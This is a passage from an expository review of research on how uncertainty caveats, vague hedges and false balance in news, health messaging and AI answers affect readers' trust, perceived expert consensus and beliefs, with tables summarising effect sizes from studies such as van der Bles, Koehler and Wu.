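Although the experiment had 2,247 readers in total, only about 150 read each version of the article, so a comparison of two versions would miss a true difference of 0.2 standard deviations roughly half the time. The null results can therefore rule out large effects of a single article on belief, but not small ones.

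### Ranges and vague words

A writer can state the same uncertainty in numbers or in words. *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues, 2020) compared the two in four online experiments with 4,249 people in the United Kingdom. In the first, people read an estimate of British unemployment, the number of tigers left in India, or the rise in global temperature since 1880. One group saw only the estimate, such as a rise of 0.85°C. A second group also saw a range, such as 0.65 to 1.06°C. A third group saw no range but also read that there was some uncertainty and the figure "could be somewhat higher or lower".

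On a seven-point scale, people's trust in the figure averaged 4.52 with the estimate alone, 4.31 with the range and 3.51 with the vague sentence. Only the vague sentence made a statistically significant difference. Across all four experiments combined, the vague sentence lowered trust in the figure by 0.55 standard deviations, and the range lowered it by 0.15. The vague sentence also lowered trust in the source by 0.21 standard deviations, while the range had almost no effect on it. Scimex's *Numbers speak louder than words when communicating uncertainty in statistics* reports the same pattern in later research. Vague wording made the source seem less trustworthy, while numbers slightly affected trust in the information but not in the source.

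One likely reason is that a range limits the doubt. A reader who sees 0.65 to 1.06°C can tell that the planet has warmed whichever end is right, but a reader who sees "somewhat higher or lower" has to guess. But in the second experiment, van der Bles and colleagues halved or doubled the width of the range, and changed "somewhat" to "slightly" or "a lot", and none of these changes clearly affected how uncertain people thought the figure was. People apparently noticed the uncertainty but not how large it was, and a question about trust would not reveal that failure of understanding.

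Adding only "an estimated" or "around" before a number did not make people think the number was less certain. This supports the objection that readers skip stock phrases, at least single-word ones.

The researchers also tested the formats on the BBC News website. On 15 October 2019, readers of a story about unemployment saw the rate as 3.9%, as "an estimated 3.9%", or as an estimated 3.9% with a range from 3.7% to 4.1%. Among the 1,531 people who answered a short survey, those who saw the range thought the figure slightly less certain, but trusted it and the statisticians behind it about as much as the others did. The result is encouraging for ranges, although the participants chose to take part and about three-quarters were men. The verbal version used only "estimated", which people had already failed to notice in the online experiments, so the result doesn't show that vague words are harmless.

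### How large the average effects are

Guo and colleagues express their results as Cohen's d, the difference between two group averages in standard deviations:

d = (average with the caveat − average without it) / standard deviation

By convention, an effect of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. They use three kinds of uncertainty instead of four, merging known gaps and the provisional nature of science into "epistemic" uncertainty. Their "attitudes" include beliefs. Bracketed values in the table are not statistically distinguishable from zero.

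| Kind of uncertainty | Perceived uncertainty | Credibility | Attitudes | Intentions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consensus | 0.41 | (−0.08) | −0.12 | (−0.12) |
| Epistemic | 0.29 | 0.09 | (−0.05) | (−0.07) |
| Technical | 0.13 | (−0.06) | −0.15 | (0.04) |

The first column is the most direct test of whether readers take caveats as signs of doubt. On average they do, and they see the most doubt when a text reports disagreement. The effects on everything else are small. Suppose that 80% of readers would accept a claim without a caveat, and that the strength of their belief follows a bell curve. A shift of −0.12 would lower acceptance to between 76 and 77%, or about 35 fewer readers in every 1,000. A shift of −0.15 would lower it by about 45 in every 1,000. Nobody could detect the −0.12 shift in one reader, but in a text with a million readers it would change whether 35,000 people accept the claim.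 The positive effect on credibility is smaller, at 0.09.

These estimates are also shaky. The estimate for technical uncertainty's effect on attitudes rests on three studies, too few to conclude that a range does more harm than a report of disagreement. The effect of consensus uncertainty on attitudes is barely statistically significant, and its effect on intentions, which is the same size, narrowly misses significance. An average over many topics and wordings can also hide large effects from a few caveats.

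A newer synthesis, *The impact of uncertainty communication on trust in its sources* (Dries, Schneider and colleagues, 2026), combined 28 studies and found that communicating uncertainty had no average effect on trust in the source. Of the 28 studies, 23 had found no significant difference, and the combined result was the same in the seven studies without major flaws. A common flaw was that the version without a caveat left the uncertainty out in some studies but presented the finding as certain in others, so the studies didn't all make the same comparison. Most of the studies also used invented communicators, whom readers had no earlier reason to trust or distrust.

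### Disagreement and specific gaps

In their 2020 review, Gustafson and Rice list 17 publications in which reported disagreement had a negative effect, and say they found none in which it had a positive one. They also say technical uncertainty had either positive effects or no effect. Their own table includes exceptions to both claims. In an experiment on electromagnetic fields, reported disagreement improved readers' view of the state of scientific knowledge, and in work on chemical hazards, giving a range made the source seem less expert. Still, the overall contrast between disagreement and technical uncertainty is clear. Known gaps had mixed effects, with positive results in six publications and negative ones in seven.

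This review counts several outcomes as "negative." In some of the 17 publications, the only significant drop was in how certain readers thought scientists were, while readers' own attitudes stayed the same. So readers can conclude that scientists are less certain without immediately changing their own attitudes. The next section describes experiments that test this more fully by showing readers two opposing experts.

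Sources also lose more credibility by disagreeing than by all admitting that they don't know. The review *Communicating uncertainty about facts, numbers and science* describes research in which sources were less credible when half the experts said aluminium was linked to Alzheimer's disease and half denied it than when all of them agreed that the link was uncertain. In *Conflictive Uncertainty*, people judging information about how well a medicine worked rated the sources' credibility at 38 on average when the information conflicted and 49 when it was merely ambiguous, a difference of half a standard deviation. The gap was almost as large when the sources were doctors.

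Stating a real and specific uncertainty usually lowers readers' trust only a little, while suggesting that experts disagree tends to lower it more. A vague statement such as "there is some uncertainty" lowered trust more than a range did in the experiments by van der Bles and colleagues. Not every study fits this pattern. *Navigating doubt* reports that uncertainty about a new treatment made people think the treatment less effective and less acceptable, whatever the source of the uncertainty.

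### When admitting uncertainty helps

The communication researcher Jakob Jensen has tested how readers respond when news about cancer research mentions the studies' limitations. In a 2008 experiment with 601 students, readers of the more heavily hedged stories found both the scientists and the journalists more trustworthy, though no more expert, when the scientists who had done the research disclosed the limitations themselves. In a 2011 experiment with 1,082 students, hedging reduced fatalism about cancer, roughly the feeling that nothing one does will prevent it, and did not increase scepticism about medicine. In this experiment, though, trust in the medical profession was higher when outside researchers pointed out the limitations. In a third experiment, with 880 adults in 2017, disclosing limitations had no significant effects, but disagreement among scientists increased fatalism and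 hostility to health advice.

Jensen's results don't settle who should disclose a limitation, but they do contradict the fear that any admission of uncertainty drives readers away.

Admitting uncertainty can also limit the loss of confidence if the first estimate turns out to be too optimistic. Stedtnitz, Szewach and Johns tested this in *Public reactions to communication of uncertainty* with 2,165 British adults in December 2020, as COVID-19 vaccinations were beginning. Everyone saw an estimate of either the safety or the effectiveness of a hypothetical vaccine. Some also saw a confidence interval, a range showing the estimate's precision. The interval did not significantly reduce belief in the figures or willingness to take the vaccine. Participants then received an update that was worse than the estimate but just inside the interval. Those who had seen the interval lost less confidence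 in the vaccine than those who had seen only the estimate.

*Uncertainty communication, trust and health promotion* describes a similar result for trust in a government representative. Both results depend on later bad news falling within the limits the communicator gave. A caveat about the cause of the seasons cannot have this benefit, because astronomers are not about to find that Earth's tilt matters less than expected.

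Telling readers about uncertainty can make them less willing to act, even when the uncertainty is real. In the Norwegian and American trials, which used the question of whether wearing glasses protects people against COVID-19, participants were less inclined to wear glasses after reading about the uncertainty or seeing a margin of error. *Alternative Presentations of Overall and Statistical Uncertainty for Adults’ Understanding* notes that this is logical, since people have less reason to do something if its benefit is less certain. A health agency might count the result as a failure if it wants people to wear glasses, but need not if it wants them to make an informed choice.

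### "Might" and "the study suggests"

The studies so far mostly added whole phrases or sentences about uncertainty. *Generics in science communication* (Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues, 2026) examines smaller changes to the wording of a conclusion. A generic is a present-tense statement about a whole category that does not say how many members it applies to, such as "Statins reduce the risk of major adverse cardiovascular events". The researchers took 18 generics from psychology and medicine papers and rewrote each in the past tense ("reduced") and in a hedged form, with either "might" or "the study suggests that". They asked 192 laypeople and 240 people with advanced degrees, most of them in psychology or biomedicine, to rate conclusions on five-point scales. The averages below also include 100 responses from two AI models.

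| Change from the generic | How widely the conclusion applies | How credible it is | How likely people are to read more, share it or use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past tense | −0.36 | +0.05 | −0.05 |
| Hedged | −0.30 | −0.14 | −0.07 |

Both changes made the conclusion seem narrower, but only hedging made it less credible. A writer can therefore report what the study found in the people it examined, which avoids overgeneralising without suggesting that the finding is doubtful.

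Psychologists and biomedical researchers thought the generics applied less widely than laypeople did, by 0.32 and 0.48 points respectively, and found them less credible. Hedging also narrowed the conclusions more for psychologists than for laypeople. A scientist who hedges to limit a claim's scope may therefore be relying on a convention that many readers only partly share.

Participants also chose the best wording for a hypothetical finding about a treatment. Of the human participants, 64% preferred "This study suggests" and only 6% preferred the bare generic, which many thought was too strong a claim for a single study. They thought "might" was too weak. One wrote that it "is guarded to a point where it avoids stating anything at all". These comments suggest that "might" caused most of the loss of credibility, but the ratings combine the two hedges, so they can't confirm this.

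The reason people gave for preferring "This study suggests" doesn't apply to settled claims. The phrase means that the evidence is one study, which is helpful to know when it is true. If decades of converging evidence support a claim, the phrase would understate that evidence even if the study it referred to were real.

### From new findings to settled ones

Most of these experiments tested hedges on findings that were new or uncertain, where becoming slightly less sure can be the right response to a grounded caveat. Van der Bles and colleagues point out that it is reasonable to trust a number less after learning that it is imprecise. The same change is a mistake when the claim is settled and the caveat is empty. A small average effect is reassuring to an honest communicator in both cases, because it means that admitting real uncertainty lowers belief only slightly and that most readers won't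 be misled by an empty caveat.

The effect could be larger or smaller for settled claims. Readers who already know the accepted explanation may ignore a vague doubt about it, or they may be surprised and take it more seriously than readers of news about a single new study, who probably expect some uncertainty. In *The effect of uncertainty communication on public trust depends on belief–evidence consistency*, Dries, McDowell and colleagues (2025) proposed that admitting uncertainty reduces trust more the better the evidence fits what people already believe, as it would for many settled claims. But Van der Bles and colleagues found that people's attitudes to immigration did not change how they reacted to uncertainty about migration figures.

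The most reassuring results concern ranges, which are rarely available for settled claims. A writer can give a range for the temperature rise because it is a measured quantity, but not for whether the tilt of the Earth's axis causes the seasons. An empty caveat on that claim would have to use vague words, a remark that science may change, or a hint that experts disagree. Vague words and disagreement did the most damage in the experiments. But the hints in AI answers may be milder. Gustafson and Rice's article mentioned expert disagreement four times and ended with scientists who rejected the claim itself, while a hint such as "Scientists may still be debating other causes" is a single clause that names no one.

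The claim about vibrating machinery in that experiment is fairly close to a settled claim that readers are meeting for the first time. Scientists are confident that long exposure does harm, and most of the public has no view on it. Reported disagreement lowered credibility compared with the other caveats, but there was only weak evidence that it lowered belief. Peters and colleagues also used some well-established conclusions, such as the one about statins, but the published averages combine them with less certain ones.

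Gustafson and Rice also raise the possibility of "uncertainty transfer", which they did not test. Readers who learn that scientists disagree about the effects of climate change might conclude that scientists also disagree about whether it is happening or what causes it. Researchers could not detect this mistake by asking readers whether they believe the stated claim. They would have to ask what readers think the scientists disagree about.

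Trust can also make an empty caveat more harmful. In Jensen's 2008 experiment, scientists who disclosed real limitations seemed more trustworthy. If disclosing a limitation that does not exist has the same effect, an empty caveat could make readers less sure of a settled claim and more inclined to trust the writer who misled them.

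## What false balance does to readers

Gustafson and Rice tested four kinds of uncertainty and found that reports of disagreement among experts changed how readers saw the science the most. Journalists often go further and quote someone from each side. This is fair when the evidence is divided, but when the evidence strongly favours one side, it becomes false balance because it presents the two positions as comparably supported.

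In 2018, BBC Radio Cambridgeshire invited the Green Party campaigner Rupert Read to debate the question "Is climate change real?" with Philip Foster, who was known for denying it. Read refused, and the station held the debate with another guest. Listeners could infer from the format alone that scientists were split, because a broadcaster would be unlikely to stage a debate on a settled question. *The epistemic dangers of journalistic balance* defines false balance as improperly representing a conflict of views as though both sides had comparable standing.

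In false balance, someone argues the other side. Foster had a name, a record and time to make his case, so listeners could judge both him and his argument. The clause "though scientists may still be debating other causes" only hints that another side exists, and gives readers no speaker or argument to judge. The experiments on false balance therefore tested a stronger and more detailed signal than most caveats give.

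### Why perceived consensus matters

Most of these experiments measure perceived consensus, a reader's estimate of how far experts agree. Few people can check the evidence on climate or vaccines themselves, so their best evidence is often what they think experts believe. Sander van der Linden and colleagues developed the gateway belief model in work on climate change. In this model, people who learn that scientists agree become more likely to accept the claim and to worry about the problem, and these changes then increase their support for action.

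In *Highlighting consensus among medical scientists increases public support for vaccines*, van der Linden, Clarke and Maibach (2015) showed 163 American adults a message that 90% of medical scientists agree on a claim about vaccines, such as that they are safe. A control group of 43 adults saw no such message. Those who saw the message estimated scientific agreement at 89.8% on average, compared with 83.9% in the control group. Their belief in a link between vaccines and autism was 0.55 standard deviations lower, and their support for vaccines was 0.44 standard deviations higher.

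The control group was small, and the first result is less impressive than it looks because many people who saw the message were probably repeating the 90% they had just read. By van der Linden and colleagues' figures, estimates had a standard deviation of about 7 points in the message group, compared with 17 in the control group. Repetition can't explain the lower belief in an autism link, since the message gave no number for that.

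The legal scholar Dan Kahan is the best-known critic of the gateway belief model. In *The "Gateway Belief" Illusion* (2017), he reanalysed an earlier experiment in which van der Linden and colleagues told people that 97% of climate scientists agree on human-caused climate change. The message clearly raised people's estimates of how many scientists agree. But Kahan found that people who read it did not differ significantly from the control group in their beliefs about climate change or their support for action.

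Part of the dispute is about estimating how much a message changes belief by raising perceived consensus. Suppose a message raises perceived consensus by *a* points, and people's belief is *b* points higher for each extra point of perceived consensus. The model's estimate is then *a* × *b*. Random assignment guarantees only that *a* is an effect of the message. The number *b* comes from comparing people who differ in many other ways, and some may assume that scientists agree because they already accept the claim. The product can therefore be well above zero even if the message changed nobody's belief in the claim.

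A later experiment with 10,527 people in 27 countries supports a weak version of the model. Većkalov, Geiger and colleagues (2024) found that a consensus message corrected people's estimates of scientific agreement by 0.47 standard deviations, but strengthened their beliefs about climate change by only 0.06 to 0.10. The message did not directly increase support for public action. If false doubt has the reverse effect in similar proportions, it will distort readers' sense of what experts think much more than their own beliefs. Gustafson and Rice's experiment on uncertainty frames had the same pattern.

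### When readers know the full count

Journalists who want to quote both sides without misleading anyone can also report how many experts hold each view. Koehler (2016) tested an ideal version of this remedy in *Can Journalistic "False Balance" Distort Public Perception of Consensus in Expert Opinion?* by giving every reader a complete count.

In one experiment, 393 people each read a statement about economics and the percentages of a real panel of leading American economists who agreed with it, disagreed or were uncertain. About half also read one short comment from an economist who agreed and one from an economist who disagreed. Two of the four statements had strong support:

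| Subject of the statement | Agree | Uncertain | Disagree | Chance that two panel members share an opinion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A carbon tax is a cheaper way to cut emissions than fuel-economy rules | 93% | 5% | 2% | 87% |
| Letting taxis charge more at busy times benefits consumers | 86% | 10% | 4% | 75% |
| Automation is a central reason for stagnant wages | 40% | 35% | 24% | 34% |
| A higher minimum wage makes it harder for low-skilled workers to find jobs | 38% | 27% | 36% | 35% |

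The last column shows the chance that two economists chosen at random share an opinion, meaning that both agree, both are uncertain or both disagree. This is the sum of the squares of the three percentages. For the carbon tax, it is 0.93² + 0.05² + 0.02² = 0.87. Koehler asked readers to estimate this chance, rate the overall agreement on a seven-point scale, and predict how many of 20 further economists would agree with the statement.

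The comments told readers nothing new about how many economists disagreed. Yet readers who saw them perceived clearly less agreement on the carbon tax and taxi fares than readers who saw only the percentages. On the two divided issues, the comments made little difference. When asked whether economists agreed enough to guide government policy, readers who saw the comments also distinguished less sharply between the strongly supported issues and the divided ones. Showing the percentages before or after the comments made no detectable difference to perceived agreement.

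The distortion was modest and varied by question. It was clearest in the overall rating, weaker in the estimate for two economists, and not statistically significant in the prediction for 20 more. Readers may have used the percentages properly when a question made them look back at the table, and relied more on the comments when giving a general impression. Most people who finish an article or an AI answer probably remember only a general impression.

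Koehler found a similar effect with films. In three versions of an experiment, people saw how many positive, mixed and negative reviews each of ten unnamed films had received, then estimated each film's score out of 100 on a website that combines reviews. Five films were widely praised and five had divided the critics. Some people also read excerpts labelled as coming from the most positive and the most negative review. Those people distinguished the two groups of films less well than people who saw only the counts, by 0.29, 0.35 and 0.59 standard deviations in the three versions.

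The difference was largest in the version where people had to rate each excerpt before judging the film, so the effect seems to grow with attention. Even there, the scores changed little. People who read the opposing excerpts gave the praised films an average of 84.0, compared with 88.9 for those who saw only the counts. The two groups scored the other films almost identically.

Koehler offers several explanations. Readers may fail to discount a comment that someone chose because it was unusual. In an older experiment, people who watched an interview with a cruel prison guard generalised to other guards despite knowing he was not typical. Readers may also divide opinion into two camps and lean towards assuming an even split, or feel less sure of everything after seeing a disagreement. The students in Swann and colleagues' experiment did discount questions drawn from a fishbowl, but a dissenting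 economist's comment differs from those questions because it expresses an economist's opinion.

The experiments dealt with films and economics rather than natural science, and focused on how readers saw the experts, not on what they came to believe. Earlier studies on scientific topics had mixed results. As Koehler recounts, Dixon, Clarke and colleagues found that balanced articles about vaccines and autism made readers perceive more disagreement among experts. But when Corbett and Durfee added a dissenting expert's comments to a newspaper article, they found no reliable effect on readers' perception of how certain the science was. Jensen and Hurley gave people pairs of conflicting articles, which increased perceived uncertainty on one issue and reduced it on another.

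### Can a stronger statement of the evidence help?

*When Fairness Is Flawed* (Imundo and Rapp, 2022) reports three experiments on climate change. Contrarian views lowered perceived consensus even when people also read the consensus view, and whether or not the contrarian had relevant expertise. A caveat that mentions unnamed dissenters may therefore also influence readers.

Imundo and Rapp also tested a weight-of-evidence statement, which tells readers where most of the evidence and expert opinion lie. According to Northwestern University's *False balance in news coverage of climate change makes it harder*, emphasising the consensus reduced the weight people gave to climate change deniers. This is compatible with Koehler's finding that some distortion remains when readers know the count, since knowing the count may still reduce it. He also cites earlier studies in which weight-of-evidence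 information reduced the effect of false balance.

A broadcaster could also show the weight of evidence by inviting more guests from the stronger side. Schmid, Schwarzer and Betsch tested this in three laboratory experiments with 887 people, nearly all students (*Weight-of-Evidence Strategies to Mitigate the Influence of Messages of Science Denialism*, 2020). Participants read about vaccination against an invented disease, then watched a mock television discussion. In some versions, three advocates of vaccination faced three opponents, and in others, five advocates faced one opponent.

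The discussion made people less favourable to vaccination and less willing to get vaccinated, and having more advocates did not reliably reduce the damage. This was true whether one person from each side spoke, as in the first two experiments, or everyone did, as in the third. Rebutting the opponent's arguments helped much more. Schmid and colleagues did not ask participants how much they thought scientists agreed, so the extra advocates might have made them believe there was more agreement without protecting their attitudes to vaccination.

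An AI explanation with five sentences about the Earth's tilt and one clause of doubt resembles the discussion with five advocates of vaccination and one opponent. The experiment gives some reason to suspect that the amount of supporting text will not cancel the clause's effect on readers. The comparison is imperfect, though, because the opponent made arguments about safety and the honesty of health authorities that people could remember and repeat.

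Schmid and colleagues also had some participants read a short explanation of false balance before the discussion, without saying whether the discussion would be an example. This warning reduced the drop in people's willingness to get vaccinated and in their confidence in the vaccine in both experiments that tested it, and protected their general attitude in one. The effects were small. After allowing for other factors, the warning accounted for at most 4% of the variation in how people's answers changed, while a rebuttal accounted for up to 15%.

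*Neutralizing misinformation through inoculation* (Cook, Lewandowsky and Ecker, 2017) found stronger protection against false balance about climate change. False balance lowered perceived consensus, particularly among supporters of free markets, but this effect disappeared among people who had first read either an explanation of the misleading technique or a statement of the scientific consensus. In a second experiment, the misleading text was about a petition in which thousands of supposed experts reject human-caused warming, and the warning compared the petition with old cigarette advertisements that cited thousands of doctors.

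An AI system would do better to leave out empty caveats than to warn readers about them. A general warning might also teach readers to distrust grounded caveats, as reflexive caveats can.

### Doubt as a strategy

BaerbelW and Cook (2022), in *Reasons to avoid false balance and fake debates*, note that false balance in the media is often inadvertent. Companies and lobbyists have also spread doubt on purpose. In 1969, when the evidence that smoking causes lung cancer was already strong, a tobacco executive wrote in an internal memo that "Doubt is our product". The industry only had to convince smokers that the safety of cigarettes was an open question. In 2002 the political consultant Frank Luntz gave American Republicans similar advice on global warming, telling them to keep the lack of scientific certainty at the centre of the debate.

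An AI system can add an empty caveat without any such aim, but the memos show that people with a lot of money at stake expected hints of doubt to work. They could have been wrong, so this is weaker evidence than an experiment.

### "Studies have not ruled out the possibility"

The closest real case to an empty caveat comes from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the main US public health agency. Until November 2025, its page on vaccines and autism read, as Good Morning America quotes it, "Studies have shown that there is no link". In the new version, CDC's *Autism and Vaccines*, the agency says that the statement "vaccines do not cause autism" is not based on evidence, because studies "have not ruled out the possibility" that infant vaccines contribute to autism.

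Like "all science is provisional", these words would fit almost any statement that something is harmless, since no set of studies can rule out every possible effect. The page still has its old heading, "Vaccines do not cause Autism", but now with an asterisk and a note at the bottom that scientists have not identified the root causes of autism. That is a poor reason to doubt the heading. Scientists can have good evidence against one suspected cause without knowing the real ones, just as a detective can clear a suspect who was abroad without knowing who committed the burglary.

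The page does cite more specific evidence, a 2012 review by the Institute of Medicine that judged the evidence inadequate to accept or reject a link between autism and the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and whooping cough. A caveat that researchers have studied this vaccine less than the one against measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) would be justified. But the page uses a gap in the research on particular vaccines to cast doubt on infant vaccines in general. It acknowledges that reviews found no association between MMR and autism and rated the strength of that evidence as high, then disputes the underlying studies.

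*Knowledge and Misinformation Regarding Autism Risk Factors* reports that no credible evidence has linked vaccines to autism since a journal retracted the 1998 study that started the scare, and that numerous studies have found no association. The CDC page also announced a new government assessment of the causes of autism. Nine months later, Seitz and Armour (2026), in *Kennedy’s Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls as Trump Orders Baseless Changes*, reported that research under the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., had yet to produce evidence that vaccines cause autism.

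The psychologists Robert Böhm, Alina Schneider, Cornelia Betsch and Lau Lilleholt tested the change in wording in *CDC communication undermines trust in vaccines*, which *Science* published in April 2026. LISAvienna's *Communication from the US health authority CDC fuels scepticism about vaccines* reports that they assigned 2,989 American adults to read the earlier CDC statement, the new one, or, as a control, neither. Those who read the new statement thought side effects more likely, were less sure that vaccines are safe, and were less inclined to get vaccinated. They also trusted the CDC less and were more likely to endorse reasoning typical of science denial, such as demanding impossible standards of proof.

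CIDRAP's *Words matter* reports that the effect was similar across political affiliations. Nautilus' *Vaccine Hesitancy in an Era of Misinformation* (2026) quotes the researchers as concluding that the earlier statement tended to reduce uncertainty and promote the intention to vaccinate, while the new one did the opposite. If so, a writer who replaces a plain statement of a settled claim with a doubtful one both takes away readers' reassurance and gives them doubt.

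This is good evidence that an official hint of doubt can change how people see a risk, and the experiment used wording that a real agency had published. It is less clear that the phrase "not ruled out" caused the change. According to CIDRAP, the second group also read that health authorities had ignored studies supporting a link. That accusation of misconduct could explain much of the loss of trust and the increase in conspiratorial thinking. The experiment also measured people's intentions, not whether they later got vaccinated.

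The experiment also doesn't show how many people the change reached. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Americans more likely to accept guidance from AMA than CDC* describes a survey of 1,006 adults in the week after the change. Half of them did not know which message about autism was on the CDC's site, and only 20% picked the new wording, Medical Economics (2025) reports. People who never read a caveat can't be misled by it, but readers of AI answers are more likely to see one because they have usually asked the question and are waiting for the reply.

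Many Americans were already unsure whether vaccines are linked to autism. In Gallup polls cited in *Knowledge and Misinformation Regarding Autism Risk Factors*, only 6% of adults believed in a link in 2015, while 52% were unsure. In 2019, 10% believed in one and 46% were unsure. KFF's *A CDC Website Change May Contribute to the Public’s Uncertainty on Vaccines* (2025) also finds that most people are uncertain rather than firmly attached to false beliefs. Such readers have little settled knowledge to weigh against a new doubt, so false balance may have less effect on a subject like the seasons, where many readers remember the explanation from school.

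The University of Copenhagen's *Uncertainty-based communication fuels vaccine scepticism* (2026) reports the researchers' view that writers should communicate uncertainty in proportion and relate it to the whole body of research. The researchers do not conclude that authorities should hide it. A statement that no study can prove a complete absence of risk would follow their advice if it also included how many children researchers had followed and what they had found.

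### From a quoted dissenter to a single clause

Some of this evidence probably applies to a one-clause caveat in an AI explanation. Koehler's readers perceived less agreement even with the exact figures in front of them. A reader who asks an AI system about the seasons rarely gets a count of astronomers, so the clause may be the only information about expert opinion in the answer. Imundo and Rapp's results suggest that a dissenter can lower perceived consensus without any particular expertise. The CDC's new statement made people more doubtful even though it named no opposing expert.

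The differences mostly support the sceptic. A one-clause caveat makes no argument, takes a second to read and isn't presented by a person. In the film experiments, the effect was largest when people had to attend to each excerpt, and few readers will attend that closely to half a sentence. The CDC also has official authority on health, and its change of position was news, whereas readers may regard an AI system's caveat as habitual.

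A caveat can mislead a student who still accepts the tilt explanation, if it leaves them thinking that astronomers are divided over it. Its effect on belief in the explanation itself seems likely to be small, at least for a single answer on a familiar topic. Even full false balance has had uneven results, as in Corbett and Durfee's study, and a change in perceived consensus moves beliefs only slightly. A vague clause should move them less than a quoted dissenter does.

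A hint of dissent can sway readers as much as a quotation or more, because a quotation can reveal how minor the dissent is. The economist whom Koehler quoted against higher taxi fares at busy times wrote, "This is probably a good policy, but some people will lose." Readers can see from this that the economist largely accepts the policy. Readers told only that "scientists may still be debating other causes" can't tell how many scientists are debating them, if any. An experiment could compare the two by giving people the same explanation with no caveat, with that vague clause, or with a named dissenter's objection, and then asking how many scientists they think reject the explanation.

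## What hedged AI answers do to readers

Most researchers who have varied the hedging in AI answers were worried about too little hedging, not too much. AI systems sometimes give wrong answers in a confident tone, and readers who accept those answers are overrelying on the system. The hedges in these experiments usually amount to "I'm not sure", which is about the system, whereas the news stories used by Gustafson and Rice described what scientists did not know or disagreed about. The experiments are therefore better evidence on whether a hedge makes readers doubt an answer than on whether it makes them doubt the science.

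### The case for hedging

Readers tend to trust AI answers too much. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) had 122 Americans read answers from three language models and estimate the chance that each was correct. The researchers deliberately included many hard questions, and the models answered only 50 to 63% of all the questions correctly. Participants generally overestimated the answers' accuracy. They were also poor at telling right answers from wrong ones. Between a right answer and a wrong one, they gave the right one a higher rating only about 59 to 60% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The models' internal probabilities were higher for the right answer 75 to 78% of the time.

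In a second experiment, another 179 people read answers that began with phrases such as "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure". They trusted the answers more when the wording was more confident. Steyvers and colleagues then simulated a system that hedges only when it is unsure by keeping just the ratings where the wording matched the model's internal confidence. In that subset, people estimated the answers' accuracy more closely and were better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. But their own answers did not improve, because most knew too little about the subjects to replace a doubtful answer with a better one. When they overruled the model, they were right 33% of the time, while the model would have been right 39% of the time.

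Overreliance is not limited to English. Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025), in *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, showed bilingual people the opening words of AI replies to hard geography questions and asked whether they would rely on the reply or look up the answer. On average, they relied on 65% of the replies with emphatic openings. The researchers multiplied such rates by the share of a model's emphatic answers that were wrong on a separate set of exam questions. For English, this gives

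- GPT-4o: 0.66 × 0.11 = 0.07
- Llama 3.1 8B, a much smaller model: 0.66 × 0.38 = 0.25

So readers would accept a wrong answer in about 7 of every 100 emphatic replies from GPT-4o, and in 25 of every 100 from the smaller model. The risk shrinks as models become more accurate, and should be very small for questions a model almost always gets right.

The same bilingual people relied on hedged replies more often in Japanese than in English. Japanese speakers routinely hedge more, so readers may learn less from each hedge, as they do when a writer adds caveats out of habit. But these readers also relied more on emphatic replies in Japanese, so the difference may not be specific to hedges.

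A confident tone can also discourage readers from checking an argument. In Park, Deng and colleagues' *Critical or Compliant?* (2025), 800 people each read one AI explanation of a moral judgement, and many of the explanations contained a deliberate error. When asked whether the reasoning contained an error, 40.5% of readers said yes if the tone was confident, 47.0% if it was neutral and 50.4% if it was hedged. Judging by the averages, these percentages include false alarms from people who read explanations without an error. Tone made no clear difference to how much readers agreed with the judgement or trusted the system. The confident tone significantly reduced error reports compared with the neutral one, but the difference between neutral and hedged could be due to chance, so the experiment supports avoiding a confident tone more strongly than it supports adding hedges.

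Developers already warn users that AI can make mistakes. In an experiment on health information with 500 people, Zhou, Tu and colleagues (2026, *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"*) compared a short notice of this kind with more detailed warnings. The detailed warnings lowered trust in AI by 0.45 standard deviations but did not make people more confident about when to rely on it.

A hedge on a particular answer could supply that information. An early experiment, *"I'm Not Sure, But..."* (Kim and colleagues, 2024), supports this idea. *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* (Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues, 2025) reports that first-person hedges in that experiment made people less likely to overrely on incorrect suggestions. Wu and colleagues' own experiment shows how hedges can affect people when the suggestion is correct.

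### Hedges on correct answers

Wu and colleagues preregistered their hypotheses and analysis plan. In their experiment, each of 304 Americans rated 12 factual claims and 12 opinions on a slider from 0 to 100, and could not choose 50. They rated how likely each claim was to be true and how far they agreed with each opinion. They then read an AI answer and could move the slider again.

The answers came in six versions, combining two levels of detail with three of confidence. Less detailed answers gave one fact and one source, while more detailed ones gave at least two of each, plus statistics. Hedged answers used phrases such as "I'm not sure" or "It is not clear", emphatic answers used words such as "undoubtedly", and plain answers used neither.

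In the fact-checking task, the AI was always right, though readers didn't know this. The researchers had instructed a model to add hedges to plain answers without changing their content, so the hedges didn't reflect gaps in the evidence or the model's doubt about its answer. For example, one answer about the 2016 Summer Olympics read "I believe it might be Rio de Janeiro, Brazil" and cited the *Encyclopedia Britannica*.

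The researchers subtracted 50 from each slider position, so that a belief *x* runs from −50 to 50 and its sign shows which side the reader is on. The AI's side, *a*, is 1 or −1. They then measured two things:

- **Belief shift** is *a* × (*x* after − *x* before). If the AI supports a claim and the reader moves from 60 to 80 on the slider, the shift is +20. If the reader moves from 60 to 55, it is −5.
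- **Belief switch** records whether the reader crossed the midpoint, for example from "probably false" to "probably true".

The table gives the results for both tasks combined. The percentages in the last two columns follow from the published counts. (The paper's text gives 45.1% for readers who moved against emphatic answers, which does not fit those counts.)

| Tone of the answer | Average shift towards the AI | Readers' rating of its influence (0–100) | Readers moved against the AI | Readers misread its position |
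|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 10.6 | 56.7 | 22.7% | 10.1% |
| Plain | 15.6 | 63.1 | 17.6% | 9.0% |
| Emphatic | 13.2 | 61.9 | 17.5% | 10.2% |

Hedged answers moved readers about a third less than plain ones. Plain answers were also more likely to make readers switch sides, with about twice the odds when the answers gave little detail. Emphatic answers moved readers more than hedged ones but did not significantly increase switching. Plain answers did best on every measure except moves against the AI, where they tied with emphatic ones. This fits Grice's remark that insisting on a claim can make it sound disputed, although none of the reported tests compared plain answers directly with emphatic ones.

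Extra detail made answers more persuasive, but there was no significant evidence that it offset the hedge. Tone mattered much more to readers who started out unsure. A student meeting a scientific explanation for the first time is probably unsure too.

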